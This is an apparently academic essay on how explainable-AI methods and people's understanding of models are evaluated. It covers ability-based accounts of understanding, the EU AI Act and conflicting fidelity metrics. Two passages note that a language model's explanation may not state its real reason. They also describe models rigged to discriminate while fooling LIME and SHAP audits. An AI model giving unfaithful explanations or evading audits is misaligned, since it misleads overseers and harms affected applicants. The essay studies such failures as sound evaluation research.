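It is easier to show that someone can understand a model without understanding one of its outputs. The developer who wrote the scoring rule understands the model completely and can predict the result of any application. But if he sees only "April: 17" on a list, he cannot tell why she got that score, since 4 years and 9 marks would produce it, and so would 5 years and 7 marks. Her application might not help either. Suppose April has 6 years of experience and a clerk typed 4. The developer, reading her résumé, would expect 12 + 9 = 21 and not understand why she was rejected. To understand an output, he needs to know the input that the model received, which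 may differ from the facts about the applicant.

### Six abilities

Speith and colleagues propose that XAI researchers describe understanding in terms of abilities, meaning what a person can do with regard to a system. Several disciplines already test understanding this way. In one psychological study the paper cites, Rozenblit and Keil had people explain everyday objects with diagrams and found that the participants systematically overestimated their own understanding. Speith and colleagues think abilities suit XAI because researchers can observe them and because different people need different ones. They group the relevant abilities into six clusters: recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing.

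Recognising is grasping what a piece of information means. It is often trivial, but a layperson may be unable to make sense of a correlation matrix or an unlabelled heatmap. Recognising can be enough for a limited purpose. A hiring manager who recognises "10" as April's rank can follow the system's recommendation without knowing anything else about the system.

Assessing means accurately judging when something about the system is inadequate, or too likely to be inadequate. Common knowledge is sometimes enough, as when an image classifier labels a person as a gorilla. Unfairness is usually less obvious, and to spot it a person may need information about how the system reached its result. To test this ability, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to choose between classifiers that were equally accurate but relied on different strategies.

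Predicting means anticipating what the system will do with a given input. Forward simulation tests this ability. Predicting does not require knowing what causes the output. For example, a careers consultant who has seen a hiring system process many applications may reliably predict April's result without knowing how the system reaches it.

Intervening means acting on the system to achieve a goal. The person starts with the result they want and works back to the changes that would produce it, which is the reverse of predicting. A developer might change the model, but April can only change what she submits. In the scoring example, she needs 3 more points. If she relies on the false chart, she will think that a year of experience is worth 2.25 points, wait 16 months and reapply. Assuming the system counts parts of years, she will then score about 19.7 and be rejected again, because she needed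 to wait 18 months.

Explaining means giving the causes of an event or describing how something works in terms of its parts. An explanation can be complete or partial, such as naming some of the features that influenced a result. Unlike intervening, explaining requires a person to put their knowledge into words, but it doesn't require the technical skill to change the system.

Designing, the most demanding ability, means specifying which components a system needs and how they should work together to meet its requirements. Training a deep neural network does not count as designing it, because a developer can train one without being able to specify how the finished network works. Speith and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested the ability to design.

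They arrange the clusters in a pyramid, with recognising at the bottom, designing at the top, and intervening and explaining on the same level. The order is only a tendency. For example, someone who knows nothing about recruitment might be able to explain how the system reached a result but not assess whether the result was appropriate. An explanation should support the abilities people need for its goal, which may not include those at the top of the pyramid.

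To illustrate this, Speith and colleagues use the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's account of "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to look after their own interests when institutions make decisions about them. To plan her applications, April may only need to predict whether she will get an interview. After a rejection, she needs to know what to change. If she suspects discrimination, she has to assess whether the rejection was appropriate, and the hiring manager may need to understand the decision well enough to explain it to her.

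### Combining abilities with objects

The abilities account does not specify what a person must understand. Speith and colleagues require only that it be some aspect of the system, and they acknowledge that there are many possibilities. In a talk at the 2025 seminar, Speith named the output, the model and the explanation as separate objects of understanding. We can describe what a test measures more exactly by stating which of the six abilities it tests and which of these three objects the ability concerns. The tasks below are examples based on the scoring system.

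| Ability | The output: April's 17 | The model: the scoring rule | The explanation: the bar chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising | State what the 17 stands for | State what each number in the written rule stands for | State what the bar for experience stands for |
| Assessing | Judge whether 17 is a reasonable score for her application | Judge whether the rule is fair to younger applicants | Judge whether the chart matches the rule |
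| Predicting | No separate task | Predict Ben's result | Predict what Ben's chart will show |
| Intervening | Find a change that would have brought her to 20 | Change the rule so that years after the fifth add nothing | Correct the swapped bars |
| Explaining | Explain why she scored 17 | Explain how the system scores any applicant | Explain to someone else how to read the chart |
| Designing | No separate task | Write a rule that meets set requirements for accuracy and fairness | Devise a chart from which people can work out the rule |

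The two empty cells are for predicting and designing an output. Once April has her score, there is nothing left to predict, and predicting a score in advance tests understanding of the model. Designing applies to systems and charts but not to single results.

The same ability can be much harder to acquire for one object than for another. Speith and colleagues note that it may be easier to assess whether a single prediction relied on a protected attribute than whether the whole system is fair. April may be unable to assess the chart, because she has no access to the rule and the false chart looks as reasonable as the true one.

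These kinds of understanding can also coincide. Speith and colleagues cite a study by Piltaver and colleagues that tested how well participants could work out a decision tree's output for a given input and identify which values they would have to change to get a different output. A readable decision tree is its own explanation, so anyone who reads it correctly will also predict its output correctly. High scores on such tasks are good evidence that people understand the tree, but weaker evidence about explanations of models that nobody can read. With those models, a person can read the explanation perfectly and still predict wrongly, as the reader of the false chart did.

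### Comprehension and enabledness

Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, divide understanding into two types. Comprehension is "knowing that", which a person can put into words. Enabledness is "knowing how" to do or decide something. Each can be shallow or deep. Native speakers of English, for example, choose correctly between "I read" and "I am reading" but often cannot explain the choice, so their enabledness is deep and their comprehension shallow. A foreign student who knows the rule but cannot produce the right form in conversation has deep comprehension but shallow enabledness.

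Buschmeier and colleagues apply the model to an automated system that rejects a client's bank loan application. The client knows how to use the system's counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have led to a different decision, but knows little about how banks decide on loans. By asking about income, loan size and term, the client learns that these inputs can interact, and that small changes to several may work better than a large change to one. This deepens their comprehension. Further experiments with the inputs make the client better at predicting decisions, which deepens enabledness. Someone with enough of both has what Buschmeier and colleagues call agency and can use the knowledge flexibly to pursue their own goals.

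Speith and colleagues would describe much of the same progress as learning to predict and intervene. The main theoretical difference is that Buschmeier and colleagues don't consider comprehension an ability. This difference largely disappears in experiments, because they accept that comprehension can be observed only through abilities. They suggest pairing a task with a questionnaire, since someone who completes the task but cannot explain how or why probably has only shallow comprehension. In Speith and colleagues' terms, that person can intervene or predict but not explain. The six abilities are more useful for naming what a test requires, while the two types, comprehension and enabledness, are perhaps better suited to following how someone learns during a conversation, which is Buschmeier and colleagues' main interest. They expect the two types to support each other and doubt that very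 deep enabledness is possible without any comprehension.

Buschmeier and colleagues note that an explanation can leave someone with a very deep but false structure of knowledge. The careful reader of the swapped chart is a modest example. That reader went beyond April's case to form a general rule and applied it to someone new, which shows more than shallow understanding, but the rule was wrong.

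They are also inconsistent about what a person is supposed to understand. Early on, they describe the goal of explaining as understanding the explanandum, the thing that needs explaining. When they later distinguish subjective from objective understanding, they define the objective kind as a person's actual understanding of the explanans, the explanation itself. By that definition, the careful reader has excellent objective understanding. The loan example is better on this point, because there the ability to interpret counterfactual explanations is a skill the client must have before learning anything about the bank's decisions.

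### Abilities as signs of understanding

Some philosophers would say that all these abilities are only signs of understanding. Speith and colleagues quote a similar argument by Maya Krishnan, who wrote that an ability is "more plausibly a consequence" of interpretability than what interpretability consists in. If the same holds for understanding, a person might understand without having the ability. For example, April might know exactly why she scored 17 but be unable to explain it in the language of the interview.

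Research on learning suggests that people may understand things they can't put into words. Buschmeier and colleagues describe studies of learners who could neither solve certain math problems nor explain their solutions in words, but whose gestures conveyed information relevant to the correct solution. These learners were also more likely to benefit from further explanation. A researcher who relied only on their spoken answers would have missed what they did understand.

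People can also appear to have an ability without any understanding. Someone might repeat an explanation from memory, or guess Ben's result. In *Towards a BFO-based Ontology of Understanding in Explanatory Interactions*, Booshehri, Buschmeier and Cimiano (2024) define understanding as a private mental process, distinct from the displays that other people can observe. Saying "I see" is such a display, and people say it for many reasons.

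Speith and colleagues accept that abilities may not capture the whole concept of understanding, and that on a more demanding philosophical account, tests of ability may be only fallible proxies for it. But they want a concept that is useful for XAI, and many of the goals of XAI require the ability itself. If a manager has to explain a rejection to April, for example, an understanding that the manager cannot express does not help her. They do not count parroting as explaining or a lucky guess as predicting, and researchers can catch both by asking participants to reformulate an explanation or to make predictions for a range of changed cases. They rule out self-ratings on the same grounds, because self-ratings cannot distinguish a sense of understanding from the abilities that should go with it.

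This reply is convincing when the ability itself is what someone needs. If a study claims more than that, its test is only evidence for the claim and can mislead. Luck is the easier problem, because a participant who tosses a coin for each of ten yes-or-no predictions will get all ten right only about once in a thousand attempts. Base rates are more troublesome. If the company invites one applicant in ten, a participant who always predicts rejection will be right nine times out of ten. The careful reader of the false chart was neither parroting nor guessing, but would still pass most prediction tests with a wrong idea of the model. To detect that, the test has to include cases like Ben's, where a plausible misunderstanding leads to a wrong prediction.

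Krishnan also argues that researchers could skip understanding and work directly on goals such as fairness. Speith and colleagues answer that many goals require the same few abilities, and that researchers cannot work out how explanations contribute to a goal without some independent account of understanding. The swapped chart gives their answer some support. If the company only recorded whether April succeeded on her second application, it would learn that she had failed by a third of a point, but not whether she had misread an accurate chart or correctly read a false one, and these problems need different fixes.

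### Explanations that a language model writes

The explanations discussed so far come from a separate program, but a language model can also explain its own output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) studies three forms of explanation for language models. Highlight explanations mark the parts of the input that mattered most. Natural language explanations give reasons in ordinary sentences. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out steps before it gives its answer.

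Suppose the company now uses a language model to screen applications. The model rejects April and adds, "Her test result is good, but four years of experience is too little for this post." This sentence explains one output, the rejection, but it is also a second output of the same model. We can ask why the model rejected April, and also why it wrote that sentence. Perhaps it did weigh her experience, or perhaps it rejected her for her postcode and then wrote the sort of sentence that usually follows a rejection.

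Almost anyone can understand the sentence, which makes results about such explanations easy to misinterpret. In a study, nearly every participant would correctly identify lack of experience as the stated reason, showing that they understand the explanation. But they understand the rejection only if the stated reason is true, and they cannot tell whether it is.

Sun treats faithfulness (fidelity), plausibility and utility as separate dimensions of quality. Her "plausibility" partly concerns whether an explanation seems coherent and understandable to people, so it is close to perceived understanding of the explanation. Utility is whether the explanation helps a user achieve a goal, such as making more accurate decisions. Understanding of the model is not a separate dimension, and a user might achieve the goal without it.

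A chain of thought can be an output, an explanation and part of the process that leads to another output. The model writes the reasoning steps first, then uses them and the application as input when it writes its verdict. The steps can therefore influence the verdict, unlike an explanation written afterwards. They may still be incomplete, because the model can also use something in the application that the steps don't mention.

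A researcher can still ask separate questions about each object. To test the stated reason, the researcher could change April's experience from four years to ten and run the model again. If the model still rejects her, lack of experience was at most part of the reason. To test participants' understanding of the model, the researcher could ask them to predict the result of that change. Participants who believed the explanation would probably predict an invitation.

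#### Explaining why a conclusion is valid

In a talk at the seminar that Stumpf and colleagues documented, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defined explanations as constructions that convey "a well-founded argument about why a conclusion is valid". Such an explanation shows how a model's answer follows from facts that the model was given or treats as true. In Clark's view, it doesn't have to describe how the model reached the answer, which may be opaque.

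In work by Clark's group, a language model first generates a chain of facts and inferences that supports an answer. The group then queries the model to check whether it accepts each fact and each inference. Clark calls an explanation that passes this check "faithful", meaning that it agrees with the model's beliefs, even if the model did not use it to reach the answer. If the answer is wrong, a user can look for the faulty fact or inference and possibly correct it by updating the model.

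For some purposes, this is the better kind of explanation. Suppose the post requires a driving licence and April has none. The argument for rejecting her is then sound, even if the model reacted to her postcode. A manager deciding whether the rejection should stand may care mostly about that argument. Sam, the auditor, cannot rely on it, because the model may reject the next applicant from the same postcode even if they have a licence. The check on the model's beliefs would not help him either, since it only compares the model's outputs with each other and does not show what produced the rejection.

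Clark proposes four criteria for such explanations: the facts are correct, the reasoning is accurate, the user can comprehend the explanation, and the explanation helps the user predict the model's answers to other questions. The last two concern understanding of the explanation and of the model, so his view still requires both kinds of understanding. It drops the requirement that the explanation show why the model produced its output. A study of these explanations can report that people understood why a conclusion was justified, but it would need separate evidence to report that they understood why the model reached it.

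### Output, model and decision in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act refers to different objects in different articles. *Article 13* mainly concerns the output. It requires high-risk systems to come with comprehensible instructions and to be transparent enough for deployers, such as April's company, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". *Recital 72*, part of the Act's introductory text, extends the aim to understanding how the system works. Article 14, on human oversight, concerns both the model and the output, because overseers need to know the system's capacities and limits and interpret its results. (Speith and colleagues criticised the proposal for this article because "sufficient understanding" depends on who needs to understand what, and why.) *Article 86*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, concerns the decision that the company makes using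 the output. People significantly affected by such a decision have a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". April could use it to ask about her rejection, but it does not expressly entitle her to learn how the system would treat Ben. Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to hiring systems, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 was not postponed and applies from 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed. It is therefore unclear how far April could rely on it before December 2027.

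## Formal analysis of one criterion, fidelity

Even if XAI researchers agreed on their terms, including "fidelity", and always stated the object of measurement, two of them could test the same explanations of single outputs with standard metrics and rank them in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) explains mathematically how this happens for feature attributions and rationales. A rationale is a set of features picked out as important, without scores. Evaluators often make one from an attribution by taking the highest-scoring features.

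### Three formulas

All three formulas use an input x, such as a job application, and a function s that gives the model's score for the output being explained. For a classifier, s(x) might be the probability the model assigns to the class it predicted for x. The evaluator keeps that class fixed and computes s again for altered versions of x.

The first metric, explanation infidelity, comes from Yeh and colleagues and applies to attributions:

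infidelity = E[ (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ]

Here φ is the attribution, a list with one number for each feature. I is a perturbation, a list of the amounts by which the evaluator changes the features, so the altered input is x − I. The evaluator draws I at random from a distribution μ chosen in advance. The product φ·I multiplies each feature's attribution by the change to that feature and adds up the results. This sum is the fall in the score that the attribution predicts, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual fall. E is the average over the random draws, so infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual falls. Lower values are better.

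The other two metrics come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), who introduced them in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that process text. They apply to a rationale R:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency is how much the model's score drops when the evaluator deletes everything except the rationale. A low value is good, because it means the rationale alone produces nearly the original score. (The healthcare review used "sufficiency" differently, partly to refer to what the reader needed to know.) Comprehensiveness is how much the score drops when the evaluator deletes only the rationale. A high value is good, because it means the model depended on the rationale.

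### A model with three features

Suppose a model scores applications for an accounting job using three features, each either present or absent. A is a degree in accounting, B is a professional licence and C is a language certificate. The score is 0.1, plus 0.7 if A or B is present, plus 0.1 if C is present. Having both A and B adds no more than having one of them. An applicant with all three features scores 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.9.

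| Rationale | Score with only these features | Sufficiency (low is good) | Score without these features | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| {C} | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| {A, B} | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| {A, C} | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

{A} is a much better rationale than {C} by sufficiency, because the degree alone gets the applicant to 0.8. But {C} is slightly better by comprehensiveness, because removing the certificate lowers the output by 0.1, while removing the degree changes nothing as long as the applicant has the licence. The two measures also conflict for rationales with two features, where {A, C} has the best sufficiency and {A, B} has the best comprehensiveness.

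Changing μ can reverse which of two attributions has the lower infidelity. Suppose the first attribution gives features A, B and C the values 0, 0 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.35, 0.35 and 0.1. If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, the score falls by 0, 0 and 0.1. The first attribution matches these drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0, while the second has an infidelity of (0.35² + 0.35² + 0²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.08. If the evaluator always removes A and B together, the score falls by 0.7. The second attribution then has an infidelity of 0, because 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7, and the first has an infidelity of 0.7² = 0.49.

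Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if they rank two explanations in opposite orders for at least one model score and input. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness meet this definition because they rank {A} and {C} in opposite orders. The paper proves that every pair of the three metrics is rank-non-equivalent, using a four-feature model and three attributions, each rated best by a different metric. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score. But a single case is enough to satisfy the definition, so the proof does not show how often the metrics disagree in practice.

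### Disagreement in experiments

DeYoung and colleagues' own results contain many such reversals. They compared two ways of scoring the importance of words on seven datasets. One used attention, the weights a network gives to words as it processes a text, and the other used gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each word. On five datasets, gradients did better on comprehensiveness and attention did better on sufficiency. But the differences in sufficiency there were at most 0.015, so these reversals are weak evidence of serious conflict.

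Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, looked for inconsistency directly. They borrowed their approach from psychological testing, where a test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure and reliable if its results are consistent. Nobody could check the validity of fidelity metrics for images without knowing which pixels really mattered to the network. But an unreliable metric cannot be valid, so they tested reliability. (*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later adapted two of their tests, noting that a reliable metric may still be invalid.)

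The researchers trained a network to sort small images into ten classes and made heatmaps with four explanation methods. As a baseline they added an edge detector, which outlines shapes in an image without using the network. Their first metric replaced pixels from most to least important, so with a good heatmap the network's confidence should fall quickly. The second replaced the least important pixels first, so confidence should fall slowly. The two metrics ranked the methods in opposite orders. For example, when the researchers replaced pixels with the average colour of the dataset, gradient⊙input came first on one metric and last on the other. The edge detector did best on the second metric because it gives low importance to large patches of plain colour, which the network could lose without much effect.

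Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each metric ranked the methods consistently from image to image, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha. It equals 1 if the ranking is always the same and 0 if it is random. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. They concluded that the metrics "were not measuring the same underlying notion of fidelity". They tested only one network on one dataset, and presented the results as proof only that such metrics can be unreliable. A low alpha is also hard to interpret on its own, because one method might really be better for pictures of frogs and another for trucks.

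*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi et al., 2023) reports similar conflicts in tabular data. One of its metrics, the prediction gap on important features (PGI), is the average change in the model's output when the evaluator adds random noise to the k most important features. No theory establishes which k is right, yet on a dataset of spam emails the choice of k changed which of five sets of explanations scored best. One set came first for values of k up to 11, another from 12 to 41, and a third above 41.

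The choice of replacement values also matters. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that rankings of attribution methods are highly sensitive to the values that replace removed features. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) warn in their guidelines for tabular data that a result may reflect the evaluation procedure more than the explanation.

### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

To show where the metrics differ, Shanklin and colleagues write them all in one form with three parts. The first part is the comparisons: which altered inputs the evaluator uses, and how often. The second is an assessment rule, which turns the model's scores for the original and altered inputs into a judgment of the explanation, usually a number. The third is aggregation, which combines the judgments from all the comparisons, usually by averaging them. In symbols:

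Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜[ ℓ(ω; s) ], with ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, ω is one comparison, ν is the distribution of comparisons, ℓ is the assessment rule and 𝒜 is the aggregation. For sufficiency, the only comparison is between the full input and the rationale alone. The assessment is the score for the rationale minus the score for the full input, so higher is better, and there is only one number to average.

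The paper rewrites eight metrics this way and checks that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The table shows five of the eight. PGU, the prediction gap on unimportant features, is the counterpart of PGI.

| Metric | Altered input | Good result | What the metric tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to features | The attribution predicts the change in score | Whether attributions predict changes |
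| Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | The score falls a lot | Whether the model needs these features |
| PGI | Noise in the most important features | The score changes a lot, up or down | Whether the score responds to these features |
| Sufficiency | Everything but the rationale removed | The score stays high | Whether these features are enough |
| PGU | Noise in all the other features | The score hardly changes | Whether the other features matter little |

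Writing the metrics this way shows differences that are not clear from their descriptions. Comprehensiveness and PGI both test whether important features affect the score, but PGI ignores the direction of the effect. Suppose an explanation names a feature that counted against the output, so that altering it raises the score by 0.3. This change counts as 0.3 in the explanation's favour under PGI and 0.3 against it under comprehensiveness.

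The form doesn't cover tests of fidelity that change the model itself, because the assessment can use only the model's scores for the original and altered inputs. In one such test, ROAR, researchers remove the features the explanation marks as important from the training data, train a new model and measure how much accuracy drops.

### One relation or several

Shanklin and colleagues give three reasons why metrics of the same criterion can disagree. People may have different concepts in mind, as they often do with fairness or privacy. They may share a general concept but define it precisely in different ways for different purposes. Or they may agree on a precise quantity but estimate it with procedures that make different errors. To resolve the disagreement, researchers would have to argue about the concept in the first case, justify their definition for a particular use in the second, and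 check the procedures against each other in the third.

The paper places most of the disagreement about fidelity in the second category. It argues that fidelity is a single but incompletely specified relation between an explanation and a model. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a rationale like {A} does not. It could mean that the model needs the degree to give a high score, which is false because the licence would do instead. It could also mean that the degree is enough for a high score, which is nearly true. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second, and both results are correct. An evaluator therefore has to decide what people are supposed to learn from the explanation before choosing a metric.

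Tomsett and colleagues' conclusion suggests a different view, that the metrics measure different things and share only a name. Shanklin and colleagues agree that the metrics compute different quantities, and on either view nobody should compare a sufficiency score with a comprehensiveness score. The two views differ on what to do next. Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several metrics and investigating why they differ, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise advises evaluators to report the disagreements. This is good advice if the metrics are imperfect estimates of one quantity, but if they test different statements, a report of conflicting scores is incomplete until someone says which statement matters.

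The argument from incompleteness is convincing, at least for rationales and attributions, but the paper's other arguments are weaker. Shanklin and colleagues say that the metrics share a standard of accuracy because all of them are based on the model's scores for altered inputs, but they had excluded metrics that don't work that way. Someone who thinks fidelity concerns the model's internal computation has a different concept of fidelity, and the eight metrics are no evidence against that concept. Shanklin and colleagues do limit their conclusion to the kinds of evaluation they studied.

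The paper also argues that the differences cannot be estimation errors, because each rewritten metric reproduces its original exactly. But a procedure that estimates its intended quantity badly still computes some other quantity exactly. The rewriting shows that two formulas differ, but not whether the metrics were meant to measure the same thing. The paper accepts that some choices, such as what to put in place of removed features, could be either sources of estimation error or differences in what is measured.

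Some failures do look like plain errors. Barr and colleagues took correct explanations of a simple model and assigned a growing share of them to the wrong inputs. Scores on any reasonable fidelity metric should have worsened steadily, since it is hard to think of a purpose for which an explanation of a different input would be more accurate. Only one of the three metrics they tested behaved this way, and it was not PGI.

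### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse someone credit. Each notice must give the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Under the official interpretation of the rules, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The law therefore requires fidelity, but it doesn't require a particular method for choosing the reasons.

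Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed one method in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). The lender first groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and chooses a reference profile that the model would approve. It then switches the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's and records how much each switch changes the model's score. A factor's contribution, called its Baseline Shapley value, is its average effect over every possible order of switching. The notice lists the factors with the largest contributions. Shanklin and colleagues show that this method is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores highest on a certain fidelity metric. They also examine whether the purpose of the notices justifies two of the choices in that metric.

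The first choice is which reference to compare the applicant with. Applicants need to know why the lender refused rather than approved them, so there is reason to compare them with someone who only just qualified. If the reference has an excellent record, a factor on which the applicant was already good enough could look like a serious shortfall. Nair and colleagues' method allows a reference close to the approval threshold, but their illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues support a closer reference by citing the official interpretation, where one example compares the applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score. This support is limited, because a second official example uses the average of all applicants.

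The second choice is how to divide an effect that two factors produce together. In the paper's example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments (delinquency) add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Baseline Shapley contribution | Fall in risk score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
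| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, but the applicant would gain more by correcting either of the other factors. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give them no reason to check it. One purpose of the notices is to help people find errors and improve their applications, so this counts against the method.

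Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone is not a general solution either. If a lender adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. The ranking would therefore attribute none of the penalty to either factor. The same problem occurs in the accounting example, where removing either the degree or the licence alone changes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open, but say that anyone who uses Shapley values for notices has to explain why dividing up joint effects should determine which reasons an applicant sees.

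*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes a similar point about the arithmetic of these methods. Even when contributions add up exactly to the difference between two scores, the lender may have chosen an inappropriate reference. The contributions also may not identify what to tell the applicant. For example, a large contribution from a group of revolving-credit features could come from high use of credit, a high balance or a low limit.

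### Fidelity, plausibility and the true answer

All the metrics above compare an explanation with the model. An evaluator could instead compare it with what people expect, which measures plausibility, or with whatever determines the true answer to the task. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of "ground truth": the features that determine the correct label in the process that generated the data, and the features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the right relationships. Only the second is a standard for fidelity.

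Suppose a network labels most photographs of boats correctly by recognizing the water around them. A heatmap that highlights the water has high fidelity, but it looks wrong to most people. They expect the heatmap to highlight the boat, even though that would misrepresent the network.

The second heatmap would score higher on localization metrics, which compare a heatmap with a box or outline marking the object in the image. The pointing game, for example, counts how often the most important pixel lies on the object. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) points out that a method can raise its score on these metrics by always highlighting the foreground, regardless of what the model does. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that annotations exist for where an object is but not for the evidence a model uses. A heatmap can therefore be well localized but unfaithful, or faithful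 but poorly localized if the model relies on the background. *SVD-Fusion CAM* reports localization and fidelity separately. It also includes a randomization check. An edge detector would fail this check even if it scored well on the other metrics, because its output doesn't depend on the model.

Fidelity and plausibility can also diverge for text. In each *ERASER* dataset, people had marked the words or sentences that supported the right answer. DeYoung and colleagues found that on a set of common-sense questions, LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered inputs, did better than attention or gradients on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. But its agreement with the marked words was 0.544, where 1 is perfect, while random scores reached 0.594. Attention agreed with people better than LIME or gradients did on five of the seven datasets, but it had the lowest comprehensiveness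 of the three on all seven. Using human markings to test fidelity would therefore have led to choosing the wrong method on several of these datasets.

### Evaluation without a ground truth

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) objects to evaluating explanations by comparing them with an ideal answer or by altering inputs. It proposes three principles for evaluating attributions. A metric should allow the best explanation to differ between inputs and between models, and it should ignore how the model behaves on artificial inputs unlike any in the data.

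Localization metrics violate the principle about models, because the outline of a boat stays the same whichever network the evaluator tests. Comparing an attribution with the model itself can also mislead. For a linear model, benchmarks often treat the model's weights as the correct attribution for every input. Rawal and colleagues consider a model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Common metrics that compare only the order and signs of the features give a perfect score to any attribution that is positive for both features and higher for the first. The same attributions would also score perfectly if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, although the second feature would then hardly matter.

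Altering inputs causes different problems. Rawal and colleagues describe a model that uses only one of its two features and changes its output only when that feature crosses zero. If the feature is well above zero, small random changes never affect the output, so PGI is zero for both features. Larger changes reveal which feature matters, but they produce inputs that are unlikely to occur.

Their alternative, AXE, measures whether the features identified as important in an explanation predict the model's output. For April, the evaluator takes the top features in her explanation and finds the past applicants most similar to her on those features alone. If the model gave most of them the same output as April, her explanation passes. The evaluator repeats this for every applicant and reports the share of explanations that pass. AXE uses the model's outputs, not the true answers, so it measures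 fidelity separately from success at the task.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models rigged to hide discrimination. The models based their decisions on a protected feature, such as sex or race, but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and another method, SHAP, use to build explanations. As a result, both methods attributed the decisions to a harmless feature. Across ten rigged models, AXE always scored explanations that named the protected feature higher than those that named a harmless one. PGI failed this test three times and PGU seven times.

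This is good evidence that metrics based on altered inputs can share the blind spots of the methods they evaluate, but it doesn't show that AXE is a neutral measure of fidelity. In Shanklin and colleagues' terms, AXE's comparisons are real people who resemble April in certain respects, and it tests whether they get the same output. A feature can pass that test without affecting the model. Years of education could pass, for example, if they closely tracked the postcodes that the model used. The experiment didn't test this problem. Explanations that named a decoy scored between 0.68 and 0.77, while those that named the protected feature scored at least 0.95, so none of the decoys can have tracked that feature closely.

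A follow-up by Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, considers models that make the same predictions in different ways. It argues that comparing explanations with a fixed ideal hides these differences, and reports that AXE can reveal when a model uses protected attributes. But the 2025 version of AXE uses only the data, the model's outputs for that data and the explanations. If one model used postcodes, another used education and both gave the same output for every past applicant, AXE would give any explanation the same score for both. That may be acceptable for describing past decisions, but an auditor like Sam also has to predict how the system will treat new applicants, and the two models would treat applicants differently when their education and postcode don't match.

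## What questionnaires ask people about

Fidelity metrics leave out the person who reads the explanation. The easiest way to learn what an explanation did for April or Sam is to ask them. Researchers usually do this with a scale, a set of statements (items) that people rate from disagreement to agreement. The researchers then add up or average the ratings, which makes sense only if the items are about the same thing.

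### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, item by item

For their Explanation Satisfaction Scale, Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they understand the AI system". The name points to the explanation and the definition to the model. The items cover both and more. The printed scale has eight, each rated from 1 to 5. (A ninth, about irrelevant details, confused many of the experts who judged the draft. Later descriptions of the scale give it anything from seven to nine items.)

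Suppose the company tests two explanations of its scoring system. One person gets April's bar chart with some friendly text. Another gets only the formula, which is twice the years of experience plus the test marks, with an invitation at a score of 20. The ratings below are invented.

| What the item asks | What it is about | Chart | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do I understand, from the explanation, how the system works? | Model | 1 | 5 |
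| Is the explanation satisfying? | Explanation | 5 | 2 |
| Does it have enough detail? | Explanation | 4 | 2 |
| Does it seem complete? | Explanation | 5 | 1 |
| Does it tell me how to use the system? | Operating the system | 3 | 4 |
| Is it useful to my goals? | Explanation, for this person's purposes | 3 | 4 |
| Does it show me how accurate the system is? | Model | 2 | 2 |
| Does it let me judge when to trust the system and when not to? | Outputs, case by case | 2 | 5 |
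| Total | | 25 | 25 |

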